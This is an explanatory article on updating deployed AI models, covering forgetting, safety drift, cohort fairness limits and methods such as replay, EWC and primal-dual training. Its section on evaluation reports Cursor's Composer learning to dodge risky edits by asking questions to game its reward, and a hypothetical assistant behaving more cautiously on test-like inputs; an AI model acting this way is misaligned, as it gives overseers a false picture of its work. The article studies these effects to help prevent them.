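# Updating deployed AI models without losing old skills, safety or performance for small groups

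## What it means to update a model in use

Updating a deployed AI model means changing the numbers that determine how it behaves after people have begun to rely on it. Developers update clinical risk scores, image detectors, recommendation systems and language models, mainly because the world keeps changing after the training data is collected. But an update can also make a model lose an earlier skill, comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, or become less accurate for one group of people even as its average accuracy improves.

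A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences the next. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and training adjusts them until the network responds to inputs in a useful way. The training program shows the network an example, measures the error in its output, and changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Language models are first trained on a very large body of text (pretraining). Fine-tuning then starts from the pretrained weights and trains the model on smaller, more selective data. One form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the answers that human raters prefer,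 and developers use it to teach a model which requests to refuse.

Most language models do not learn while they are in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Nothing a user types changes the weights. The developer may collect feedback for months and use it to fine-tune a new version, but it finishes training and testing that version before releasing it to users.

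An update is any change to a deployed model's weights, from a scheduled retraining to continuous learning from use. The incumbent is the model now in service, and the candidate is the updated model its developer proposes as a replacement. Companies that run recommendation systems often compare the two in A/B tests, which give some users the candidate and others the incumbent. The *TransX Technical Report* (2026) describes three such tests of a recommender with a daily update cycle. The gains held for users with short, medium and long histories, which an overall average could not have shown. A cohort is a group whose results a developer measures separately.

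### Why a frozen model goes out of date

The Oxford paper's running example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. It was trained in January, so it has no information about software libraries released in March, and it repeats the same mistake on a team's code even after a hundred corrections. Models on consumer platforms go out of date faster. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes weekly incremental training at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, and gives shifts in user behaviour, advertiser spending and the advertising products as reasons for it.

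Leaving a deployed model unchanged therefore has drawbacks too. *When to Retrain* (2026) cites industry reports that staleness is a primary cause of falling performance and that a retraining pipeline takes hours to days from end to end. Its own experiments suggest that when the pipeline is slow, retraining on a fixed schedule is more robust than waiting for a sign of trouble. They also show that the ranking of retraining policies changes completely when a model learns from each example as it arrives, so a schedule that works for one kind of system may work poorly for another.

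### The routes by which weights change

The most thorough way to update a model is to train it again from scratch on all the old and new data. The new model can then learn what its predecessor knew, but the developer pays the full cost of training each time. Kanan, Mundt and colleagues call this approach unsustainable for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, in *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, the report of an October 2025 research seminar. Developers can also continue training from the existing weights, as happens daily in recommendation systems, so the publication Transformer overstates the case when it says that they must retrain a language model on everything whenever they want to update it.

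*GenPage* (2026) describes a model that composes Netflix homepages and says that retraining it from scratch every day would be too expensive. Instead, the team periodically runs a large training pass over a broad stretch of historical data. On each day in between, it takes the previous day's checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and trains it further on the latest day's data and a sample of older data. Mixing old examples into new training, called replay, is meant to keep the model from losing what it learned earlier. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loop for a language model inside a recommender, with new data arriving daily or hourly and a sample of general text to preserve the model's reasoning. *InitGen* (2026) describes a system that proposes ways to start an exchange with a digital assistant. Its team updates the model on a recent window of user interactions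 and skips the full supervised training.

Fine-tuning may change every weight or only a few. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small added set of weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Transformer compares it to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are useful for small amendments but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA can train two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. The thin grids together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original count. Removing the addition restores the earlier model exactly, but while it is in place it can change the output on any input.

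A system can combine several update methods. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes a system that applies low-rank changes within the hour and synchronises all weights every hour, so that the small changes do not accumulate into drift. If something fundamental has to change, such as the architecture, the model is completely retrained over days or weeks.

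A model can also be trained on how users respond to its output. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does this. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the scheme, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing none. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. Training for the highest reward therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an accept rate 28% higher. If users typed the same amount, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and the benefit was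 fewer interruptions.

Cursor updates its model so often because this method can correctly calculate how to adjust the weights only from data produced by the model being adjusted. After one step, the old data no longer fit, so the company has to release the new version to users to collect more. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025, when, by Jain's account, most other providers released a new model every few months.

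In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its larger coding model. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), each cycle collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from use of the current checkpoint, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the result. If the tests find no significant regression, the company releases the new checkpoint, as often as every five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes reinforcement learning in environments that emulate real Cursor sessions, so here too live use supplements other training.

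Other firms now sell the service. In November 2026 the business outlet Inc. Russia reported that Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, retrains openly available models on feedback from its customers' products. The outlet listed the legal-AI company Harvey and the chip maker Nvidia among those customers. So far, the only claims about how well the retrained models perform come from Trajectory itself.

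### How close deployed systems come to learning during use

Recommender systems have gone furthest towards continuous updating. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that trains continuously on a stream of user actions and sends new weights to the serving machines every ten minutes. Other copies of the model train on the same stream while being evaluated as candidates. The weights users interact with are still fixed between updates, so the system differs from Cursor's loop only in degree, but the difference matters a lot to anyone who wants to test a version before it goes live.

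Continuous weight updating remains a proposal for large general-purpose language models. S&P Global (2026) noted in February that most deployed generative systems do not update their weights while answering, contrary to the popular belief that they learn as people use them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, and its author thought it was "pretty far" off by the standards of AI timelines. Transformer warns that if every piece of user feedback changed the weights, bad actors could easily teach a model to be racist.

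Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights during use while the core model stays frozen. Its Nested Learning design gives some layers fast-changing weights and others slow-changing ones. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was no breakthrough and probably just made a model "forget a little bit less". Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an investor's podcast page, reports his view that severe forgetting is curable and that his new company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continuously. Oak Lab does not yet have a product in service.

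Some work also changes a model's weights without training. In *Weight Coding* (2026), language-model agents directly edited the weights of a production recommender, with tests on live users, although the paper does not describe the method as routine practice yet. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

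### Weights and memory

A language model can appear to learn when nothing in it has changed. When a chatbot recalls a user's name or answers from a document uploaded that morning, software has fetched the text and added it to the model's context, the input it uses to generate a reply. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) when the text comes from a collection of documents. Stored memory works the same way, but uses notes from earlier conversations.

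Changes to memory are easier to undo than changes to the weights. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) point out in *RADE*, a framework for deciding how a deployed system allocates its computation and oversight, that an operator can correct or delete a memory item without retraining. The Oxford paper says that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Abbas and colleagues therefore advise putting new information into retrieval or memory first, watching how the system uses it, and moving only what proves stable into the weights, with regression tests around each move.

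Retrieval does not replace weight updates. In November 2026, Inc. Russia described a test in which researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology invented elections, disasters and sporting events set between 2030 and 2035, so that no model could have seen the answers. Their method, Synapse, trains an existing model further on synthetic news articles and questions about those events. With Google's Gemma 3, it reached 79.07% accuracy, compared with 53.73% for an alternative method, and its advantage was most noticeable on questions that required linking several events. Retrieval worked better for exact figures, such as the wind speed of a hurricane. The test was controlled, and the researchers have not run Synapse as a continuous updating service on real news.

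A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen, because a stale or poisoned document can alter its answers. A weight update has wider effects because the same weights serve many tasks, and adjusting them for new material can disturb settings that an old task depends on. Forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on new ones. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when the loss is sudden and severe, and they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Models also need plasticity, the ability to learn new material. Every updating method has to balance plasticity against retaining old skills, since a model that never changed would forget nothing but also learn nothing. The right balance may differ for large pretrained models, which already hold a great deal of knowledge before their first update. Kanan and colleagues report that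 their seminar called for systematic studies of this question and noted how costly it is to measure forgetting across everything such a model can do.

### Why an evaluation describes only the version tested

A model's refusals of harmful requests depend on the same weights as the rest of its behaviour, so an update that can overwrite a skill can also overwrite a refusal. Safety drift is a change in safety behaviour that the update was not meant to cause. The Oxford paper uses CodeBot to show how this affects testing. Before release, evaluators establish that the assistant refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. If the weights stay fixed, those findings hold until the next version. But suppose CodeBot's weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months, it learns exploitation techniques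 from security researchers with honest purposes. Users who object to a refusal often have legitimate reasons for their request, so training on their satisfaction makes CodeBot more willing to comply. It might even become more cautious on inputs that resemble a test. The pre-release findings would then no longer describe the model, even though nobody had attacked it.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the paper does not measure how fast such drift would happen. Cursor had a real case of the same mechanism, in which training on a stand-in for user satisfaction teaches the model something else. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised it for code it had not written. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed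 the reward.

Frequent updates also make it hard for outside evaluators to keep up. If a new checkpoint went into service every five hours, a two-week evaluation could be as many as 67 versions behind the deployed model by the time it finished. Continuous testing could reduce the delay, but the Oxford paper warns that the model could then learn from the tests, and might learn to pass them without becoming any safer. It also suggests a drift bound, which would require the deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators examined. Crossing that limit would trigger a new evaluation.

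That requires a measure of distance between models, and a common choice is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. It compares the probabilities that two models assign to the possible outputs for the same input. With *P* for the incumbent's probabilities and *Q* for the candidate's, the formula is

D(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(x) ln [*P*(x) / *Q*(x)],

where the sum runs over every possible output x. Take a prompt with two outcomes, refuse or comply. The incumbent refuses with probability 0.9 and the candidate with probability 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. Identical models score 0. Swapping the two models gives 0.044, so anyone who sets a limit has to say which direction it applies to.

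The measure responds to relative changes in probability. *PREFER* (2026), a system that learns what individual readers want from review summaries, uses it for this reason. A fall in refusals from 99% to 89% scores 0.081, while a fall from 50% to 40% scores only 0.020. But averaging over many prompts can hide a large change on one of them. If a candidate matches the incumbent on 99 of 100 prompts and drops from 90% refusal to 10% on the last, the average divergence is about 0.018, half of what a drop from 90% to 80% on every prompt would produce.

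## The conditions an update must meet at once

Averages can also hide drops in performance on old tasks and in small cohorts. One way to guard against this is to treat an update as a constrained optimisation problem, which optimises one quantity while keeping others within fixed limits. *Primal Dual Continual Learning* (Elenter, Javidi and colleagues, 2023) sets out the core of this problem for a model that learns a series of tasks. Training should minimise the average loss (the error that training reduces) on the new task while keeping the average loss on each old task below a tolerance set for that task.

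A deployed model needs other limits too. The full problem is to find the weights that give the highest accuracy on the new task, subject to these conditions:

- *F*(*k*) ≤ *ε*(*k*) for every old task *k*, where *F* is forgetting.
- *S*(*j*) ≤ *σ*(*j*) for every kind of safety failure *j*, where *S* is how often that failure happens.
- *A*(*g*) ≥ *α*(*g*) for every cohort *g*, where *A* is accuracy.
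- *L* ≤ *λ*, where *L* is leakage, the share of inputs outside the update's declared scope on which the decision changes.

A candidate must meet every condition, and exceeding one by a wide margin does not make up for missing another. Each training method described below handles only one or two of the four conditions.

### What each limit measures

Elenter and colleagues measure forgetting as the best accuracy the model ever had on a task minus its accuracy now:

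*F*(*k*) = (best earlier accuracy on task *k*) − (current accuracy on task *k*).

If accuracy on a task goes from 80% to 88% to 85% over three versions, forgetting is 3 points, even though the last version is better at the task than the first. Average forgetting is the mean of *F*(*k*) over all old tasks. Researchers often report it, but it makes a weak limit because it can hide a large drop on one task. If nine tasks lose nothing and a tenth drops 20 points, average forgetting is only 2 points. *PLATE* (2026) instead defines forgetting as the loss on the old task after one update minus the loss before it.

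Safety limits need a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and the harmful-compliance rate is the share on which it gives the harmful help. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a reply can be useless without being a refusal. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on both, so developers also need a limit on over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a training method that requires the probability of a refusal to be above one threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another for every safe one.

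Cohorts can be compared in several ways. For example, a model might decide which patients a clinic refers to a specialist. Cohorts A and B have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in A and 200 in B have the disease. In both cohorts, the model refers 90% of the people who have the disease (the true positive rate, TPR) and 30% of those who don't (the false positive rate, FPR). It therefore refers 60% of cohort A and 42% of cohort B, and its decisions are correct for 80% of cohort A and 74% of cohort B.

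| Measure | Formula | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-cohort accuracy | lowest *A*(*g*) | 74% |
| Accuracy gap | highest *A*(*g*) − lowest *A*(*g*) | 6 points |
| Demographic parity | referral rate(A) = referral rate(B) | misses by 18 points |
| Equal opportunity | TPR(A) = TPR(B) | holds |
| Equalized odds | TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B) | holds |

Exact equality between groups is rare in real data, so a practical condition limits the difference between them. A limit on the accuracy gap also needs a minimum accuracy, because a developer could otherwise close the gap by making the model worse for the better-served group.

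Leakage is the share of tested out-of-scope inputs on which the candidate and the incumbent decide differently. It counts every flip, including those from wrong to right, whereas the negative flip rate counts only those from right to wrong. Bertran, Martinez and colleagues prove in *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) that the negative flip rate can't exceed either the incumbent's accuracy or the candidate's error rate. If both models are 90% accurate, up to 10% of cases can therefore go from right to wrong while another 10% go from wrong to right. On a yes-or-no decision, leakage could then reach 20% with no change in accuracy.

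### How the average can rise while a cohort collapses

Suppose a model is 90% accurate for every cohort. After an update, it is 92% accurate for the majority, who make up 95% of cases, and 60% accurate for the minority, who make up the rest. Overall accuracy rises to 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 60 = 90.4%. In 10,000 cases, the majority gets 190 more correct decisions and the minority gets 150 fewer. Worst-cohort accuracy has fallen by 30 points, and the accuracy gap has grown from 0 to 32 points. This is cohort collapse, a large fall in performance for one cohort while the overall average holds or rises. With a 95–5 split, each point the majority gains can offset a 19-point loss for the minority, so the average would still have been 90% if minority accuracy had fallen to 52%.

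Bertran and colleagues produced an even larger fall in an experiment. They trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of over 200,000 face photographs, which they divided into four cohorts by hair colour and gender. Their starting model was trained with a method that gives extra weight to whichever cohort is doing worst, and its accuracy was between 90% and 94% for every cohort. They then added photographs from a single cohort and retrained for average performance. On average across the choices of added cohort, accuracy fell by 48.3 points for the cohort that fared worst and rose by 5.5 for the one that fared best. Most of the damage came from dropping the protective method, since retraining with it kept the largest drop to 3.4 points. Another method, which compares each cohort's loss with its loss under the starting model, kept the largest drop to 1.7 points.

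But comparing an update with the deployed model protects only the performance a cohort already has. After ordinary training, the starting model was 99% accurate for one CelebA cohort and 37% for another. A rule that no cohort may lose accuracy would have accepted the 37%, so the limit for each cohort should also include an absolute minimum accuracy.

### Which earlier version to compare with

If a developer updates a model ten times and each update lowers accuracy on an old task by one point, a model that starts at 90% ends at 80%. All ten updates pass if the limit is a one-point loss against the predecessor, but only the first passes if the limit is a one-point loss against the original. The same arithmetic applies to refusal rates and cohort accuracy. At Cursor's fastest pace, a release every five hours, ten updates would take about two days.

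Research on continual learning often judges an updated model against the version just before it. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dually Constrained Parameter Projection for Continual Learning*, require the loss on old tasks to be exactly the same after the update as before. If training achieved that, no error would accumulate over successive updates. But their method and others like it keep the loss only approximately constant, with an error that grows roughly with the square of the change in the weights. The next update then starts from a slightly worse model and is judged against it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead hold every earlier task to a fixed limit, however many updates follow.

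A limit set against the original model lets later updates erase gains. If accuracy on a task improves from 90% to 95%, a one-point limit would still let a later update take it down to 89%. Comparing with the best earlier version, as the forgetting formula does, prevents this. But accuracy measurements are noisy and the highest of many is likely to be a lucky one, so the standard can rise even when the model has not improved. A sensible compromise is to use a limit against the previous version to catch sudden losses and a limit against a fixed version to catch slow ones. The fixed limit can be demanding, because to stay within one point over ten updates, a model can lose only 0.1 points per update on average, which is too little for a small test set to detect.

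### Why a weighted sum gives weaker protection

A common alternative to separate limits is to combine everything into one score, with a fixed weight for each part. This is simple, but it lets gains in one part offset losses in another. Suppose a developer scores updates by new-task accuracy minus twice the harmful-compliance rate. An update that adds 10 points of accuracy and raises harmful compliance from 1% to 5% changes the score by 10 − 8 = 2, so it looks like an improvement. A 2% limit on harmful compliance would reject it. Raising the weight from 2 to 3 would also reject it, but an update with the same harm and 13 points of new accuracy would then pass. Overall accuracy is itself a weighted sum, with each cohort weighted by its size, which is why the collapse in the earlier example didn't show.

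A hard limit on an average can fail in a similar way. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) measure how far fine-tuning lowers the log probability of a safe reply to each prompt. Suppose the average fall must not exceed 0.1, and a fall of more than 1 on any prompt is unacceptable. If the log probability stays the same on 95% of prompts and falls by 2 on the other 5%, the average fall is exactly 0.1. The model meets the average limit, even though safe replies to that 5% of prompts have become about 7.4 times less likely.

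Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the share of prompts on which performance gets much worse. In their main experiments, performance may fall by more than 0.1 on no more than 5% of prompts. Training can't use this count directly, because it jumps when a prompt crosses the threshold, so they replace it with an estimate that rises gradually and never falls below the true count. The method changes the direction of a training step only if the planned direction would break the limit, and then by as little as possible.

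They tested it on three open models with 4 to 9 billion weights, using fine-tuning data that was half harmful, and report that it outperformed the seven defences they compared it with. That is a severe test of resistance to poisoned data, but it gives little evidence about a long run of ordinary updates. Their reference is also the model at the start of fine-tuning, so small losses could accumulate from one update to the next.

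Hounie and colleagues go further and set a limit for every prompt, which reduced the worst violations in their tests on small language models. But finer limits do not always work better. When Bertran and colleagues compared the two models on each photograph instead of each cohort in the CelebA experiment above, the worst-hit cohort lost 41.1 points, almost as much as with ordinary retraining. They suggest that protection learned on individual training photographs carried over poorly to new ones.

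### Training with limits

Elenter and colleagues turn limits into penalties that change during training. Their method minimises

(loss on the new task) + Σ *m*(*k*) × [(loss on old task *k*) − (limit for task *k*)],

where the sum runs over the old tasks. Each *m*(*k*), called a multiplier, sets how much an old task counts. Training alternates between adjusting the model's weights to reduce the total and adjusting the multipliers:

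new *m*(*k*) = max{0, *m*(*k*) + *η* × [(loss on old task *k*) − (limit for task *k*)]}.

Here *η* is a small step size. If the limit is 0.30, the loss is 0.50 and *η* is 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.02 and keeps rising until the loss falls to the limit. If the loss stays below the limit, the multiplier falls towards zero and the task stops constraining new learning. These methods are called primal-dual because the model's weights are the primal variables and the multipliers are the dual variables.

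The final multipliers also measure how sensitive the new-task loss is to each limit. If a task's multiplier is 2, loosening its limit by 0.01 would lower the new-task loss by at most about 0.02. Elenter and colleagues use the multipliers to divide the replay memory, storing more examples of tasks with high multipliers. They tested the method on images, speech and abdominal CT scans. Accuracy was comparatively high and forgetting low in most settings, but the results on speech were modest when the memory was small. In some settings no method beat ordinary replay by a significant margin.

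Shrivastava, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared fixed penalties with rising multipliers on a robot-control model in *SAMBAR*. The model already had a 93.9% success rate on 32 simulated tasks, and they trained it on three more, one after another, without replay.

| Method | Success on the 32 old tasks | Success on the three new tasks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty for moving the weights | 58.3% | 0%, 42%, 80% |
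| Rising multiplier | 89.8% | 0%, 0%, 4% |
| Rising multiplier, relaxed for weights that matter less to old tasks | 88.2% | 84%, 70%, 82% |
| Replay of old examples, for comparison | 95.4% | 100%, 98%, 88% |

The fixed penalty produced a compromise that lost much of the old skill and all of the first new one. The multiplier kept rising until the weights stopped moving, which preserved the old tasks but prevented new learning. The full method did well on both old and new tasks, but the comparison favours it somewhat because it trained for twice as many steps and all the penalties had the same strength, rather than one tuned for each method.

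Similar methods exist for language models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a popular version of the problem, maximising a reward while keeping a cost below a threshold. The simplest way of alternating the two adjustments can be unstable, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a more stable one. Hounie and colleagues point out that, for neural networks, solving the version with multipliers does not necessarily solve the original problem. Training also checks the limits only on the training examples. A developer therefore still has to test the finished candidate on fresh data, even if its training included every limit.

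### When no useful candidate passes

An exact copy of the incumbent forgets nothing, refuses the same prompts and has zero leakage, so it meets every limit set against the incumbent. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore describe doing nothing as trivially safe. But the copy also learns nothing, much like the robot model with the rising multiplier. In that test, Shrivastava and colleagues required the weights to equal the old ones, and only the old model meets that limit exactly.

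A frozen model can also become less reliable as the world changes. In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) simulates a clinical risk model used for 12 months while the outcome it predicts changes in frequency. The model still ranks patients by risk equally well, but the average error in its stated probabilities rises from 0.02 to 0.12. A retention test on the original data would not reveal this. A developer should therefore require a minimum gain on current data as well as limits on how much existing performance an update may lose.

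Sometimes no model can meet all the limits. Suppose a security researcher and a criminal send a chatbot identical requests for exploit code, and the chatbot has no other information about them. If it refuses with probability *q*, its over-refusal rate on this request is *q* and its harmful-compliance rate is 1 − *q*. A 10% limit on over-refusal and a 5% limit on harmful compliance can't both hold, because the two rates add up to 100%. Retention can also conflict with new learning. If a medical guideline changes the correct answer to a question, the model has to stop giving the old answer, and the developer should remove that question from the retention test.

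Elenter and colleagues show when limits on old and new tasks are compatible. If the weights that work best for each task lie close together, a single set of weights can come close to the best possible loss on every task. The further apart the tasks are, the looser the limits may have to be. When a limit is too tight to meet, its multiplier can grow without bound, so the developer can at least see that some limit must be loosened.

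Fairness measures can also rule each other out. If two cohorts have the same TPR and FPR, the referral rate in each is

FPR + (share of the cohort with the disease) × (TPR − FPR).

In the clinic example, this gives referral rates of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 60% for cohort A and 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 42% for cohort B. When the disease is more common in one cohort, equalized odds and demographic parity can both hold only if TPR equals FPR, meaning the model refers healthy people as often as sick ones. To raise cohort B's referral rate to 60%, the clinic would have to refer another 180 people. Only 20 people with the disease are left to refer, so at least 160 of the 180 would be healthy. Even in that best case, cohort B's FPR would rise from 30% to 50%, and its accuracy would fall from 74% to 60%. A later section covers how often such conflicts appear in real models.

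Hounie and colleagues offer a partial solution when limits conflict. Their method can loosen the limit on individual prompts during training, subject to a penalty that the developer sets. A high penalty keeps the limits almost strict, and a low one lets them loosen easily. This can produce a usable candidate, but whoever sets the penalty is deciding how readily a safety limit is loosened for the sake of performance.

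Mathematics can show the trade-off a tolerance involves, but people have to decide whether to accept it. Elenter and colleagues say that a tolerance is often a design requirement and that in medicine it may come from regulation. Chakraborty suggests that regulators could require continuing evidence that a clinical model stays within agreed limits on risk. The developer should not decide alone, because it benefits from the new skill while a small cohort may bear most of the losses. Clinicians or safety staff, the regulator where there is one, and people from the affected cohorts should have a say in the tolerance before anyone sees the candidate's results. If no candidate then passes, the developer can keep the incumbent, collect more data, narrow the update or ask the same people to reconsider a limit, but quietly loosening a limit itself would defeat the limit's purpose.

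## How new training overwrites old skills, and how to limit it

Forgetting is the first of the four things an update must limit. It starts with each training step, which adjusts the weights to fit the new data regardless of the effect on old tasks.

### What one training step does to an old task

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. With *g*(new) for the gradient on the new data and *η* for the step size, one step changes the weights by −*η* × *g*(new). For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights, so

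change in old loss ≈ −*η* × [*g*(old) · *g*(new)].

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The step helps both tasks if the dot product is positive, but if it is negative, the gradients conflict and the old loss rises. For a model with two weights, an old gradient of (1, 1) and a new gradient of (−2, 1), the dot product is −2 + 1 = −1. With a step size of 0.01, the new loss falls by about 0.05 and the old loss rises by about 0.01.

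*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) breaks this sum down weight by weight in language models. Between 50% and 75% of the weights contributed to conflict. The others helped the old task, but generally too little to offset the conflict.

The weights of a well-trained deployed model already sit near the bottom of the old loss, where the old gradient is almost zero. *PLATE* notes that the damage from a small update then depends mainly on curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards in the direction of the update. Moving 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100 adds ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 to the old loss, while the same move in a direction with curvature 1 adds 0.005. Once the weights have moved, the old gradient is no longer zero, and further steps in the same direction conflict with it.

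Some training data damage old skills more than others. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proves that, for small steps, one step can damage an old answer by at most a constant times the learning rate *η* times the square root of the loss on the new batch. Four times the loss doubles this limit, which is a reason to take smaller steps on unfamiliar material. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most of the destructive gradients to "confident conflicts", where the model strongly expects one token and the training text has another. Correcting a confident answer may therefore disturb a model more than teaching it an answer where it was unsure.

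### The temporary drop at the start of an update

Old skills often get much worse early in an update and then partly recover. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) identified this pattern, called the stability gap, on seven benchmarks and found that it grows as successive tasks become less alike. Earlier studies had mostly missed it because they tested models only at the end of training on each task. Researchers have since found it in continued pretraining of language models, according to *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024).

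According to the usual explanation, summarised in *Chunking* (2023), a model starts out bad at the new task, so the first gradients are large and change the weights a lot. Harun and Kanan (2024), in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, tested this idea on an image classifier that already knew 1,000 classes and had to learn 365 more in five sessions. With conventional replay, accuracy on the old classes fell sharply at the start of each session and never fully recovered. This was partly because the output units for new classes started with random weights, which produced a large loss. Starting each unit from the average features of its class reduced the drop, as did limiting how much the rest of the network could change. The combined method needed 16.7 times fewer training steps than training on all the data together.

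Better replay alone does not remove the gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) shows that the gap appears even when training uses all the old data. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found it in four reinforcement learning algorithms. In two of them, models on the straight line between the weights before and after an update did the old task about as well as the models at either end. This means a path without the gap existed, but training followed one that reduced performance on the old task.

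Users never experience the drop if the developer finishes training and testing before release. They could experience it in a system that releases new weights while training continues, such as Sona's recommender.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets unimportant weights move freely and holds important ones near their old values. It minimises

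(loss on new data) + (*c*/2) × Σ *F*(*i*) × [*w*(*i*) − *w*₀(*i*)]²,

where *w*₀(*i*) is the old value of weight *i*, *c* sets the overall strength and *F*(*i*) is the weight's Fisher information. To calculate *F*(*i*), the developer runs the incumbent on old inputs, draws outputs from its predictions, measures how fast the log probability of each output changes with weight *i*, squares the result and averages. For a well-trained model this approximates the curvature of the old loss. With *c* = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 costs 0.25 if its Fisher information is 50, and 0.0025 if it is 0.5.

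The method needs one pass over old data and two stored numbers per weight, but the developer can then delete the data. It has two weaknesses: it treats each weight's effect as independent of the others, and its estimate is reliable only near the old weights. The strength *c* is also hard to choose, since too low a value allows forgetting and too high a value blocks learning. In the robot test by Shrivastava and colleagues, a fixed penalty caused both problems.

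### Replay and distillation

Replay adds the old task's gradient to the training step. In the two-weight example, the sum of the two gradients is (−1, 2). A step along it lowers the old loss by 0.01 and the new loss by 0.04. Without replay, the old loss would have risen, and the new loss would have fallen by 0.05.

Reusing old data requires storage, extra training and continued access to that data, which may be private or may never have been available if someone else pretrained the model. Old examples can also be out of date. Harun and Kanan cite the food-delivery company Grubhub, which trained its recommender only on new data because customers' tastes changed so fast that forgetting was desirable. Training this way cost 45 times less than retraining every day.

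Distillation uses the incumbent as a teacher. It minimises

(loss on new data) + *β* × [average D(*P*‖*Q*)],

where D is the KL divergence between incumbent and candidate, as defined earlier, and *β* sets the strength. One well-known version, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), calculates the divergence on the new task's inputs, so it needs no old data, only an extra run of the incumbent on each example. But it protects behaviour only on inputs like those it uses, and a large *β* preserves the incumbent's mistakes and outdated answers along with its skills.

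### Removing the part of a step that conflicts

Gradient projection changes the direction of a step instead of adding a penalty. If the dot product is negative, it replaces the new gradient with

*g*(new) − {[*g*(new) · *g*(old)] / |*g*(old)|²} × *g*(old).

In the example this gives (−1.5, 1.5), whose dot product with the old gradient is zero. The old loss stays about the same and the new loss falls by 0.045, which is 90% of the original progress. The share of progress kept depends on the angle between the gradients. It is only 25% at 150 degrees and zero when the gradients point in opposite directions.

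Gradient episodic memory, an early version, computes the old gradients from stored examples. Other versions protect the directions of old inputs to each layer. A layer multiplies its grid of weights by a list of input numbers, so its output on old data stays the same if the change to the grid gives zero when multiplied by every old input. *PLATE* proves that forgetting is then exactly zero. But new learning can't use the protected directions. If old inputs fill 4,000 of a layer's 4,096 dimensions, only 96 remain for new learning.

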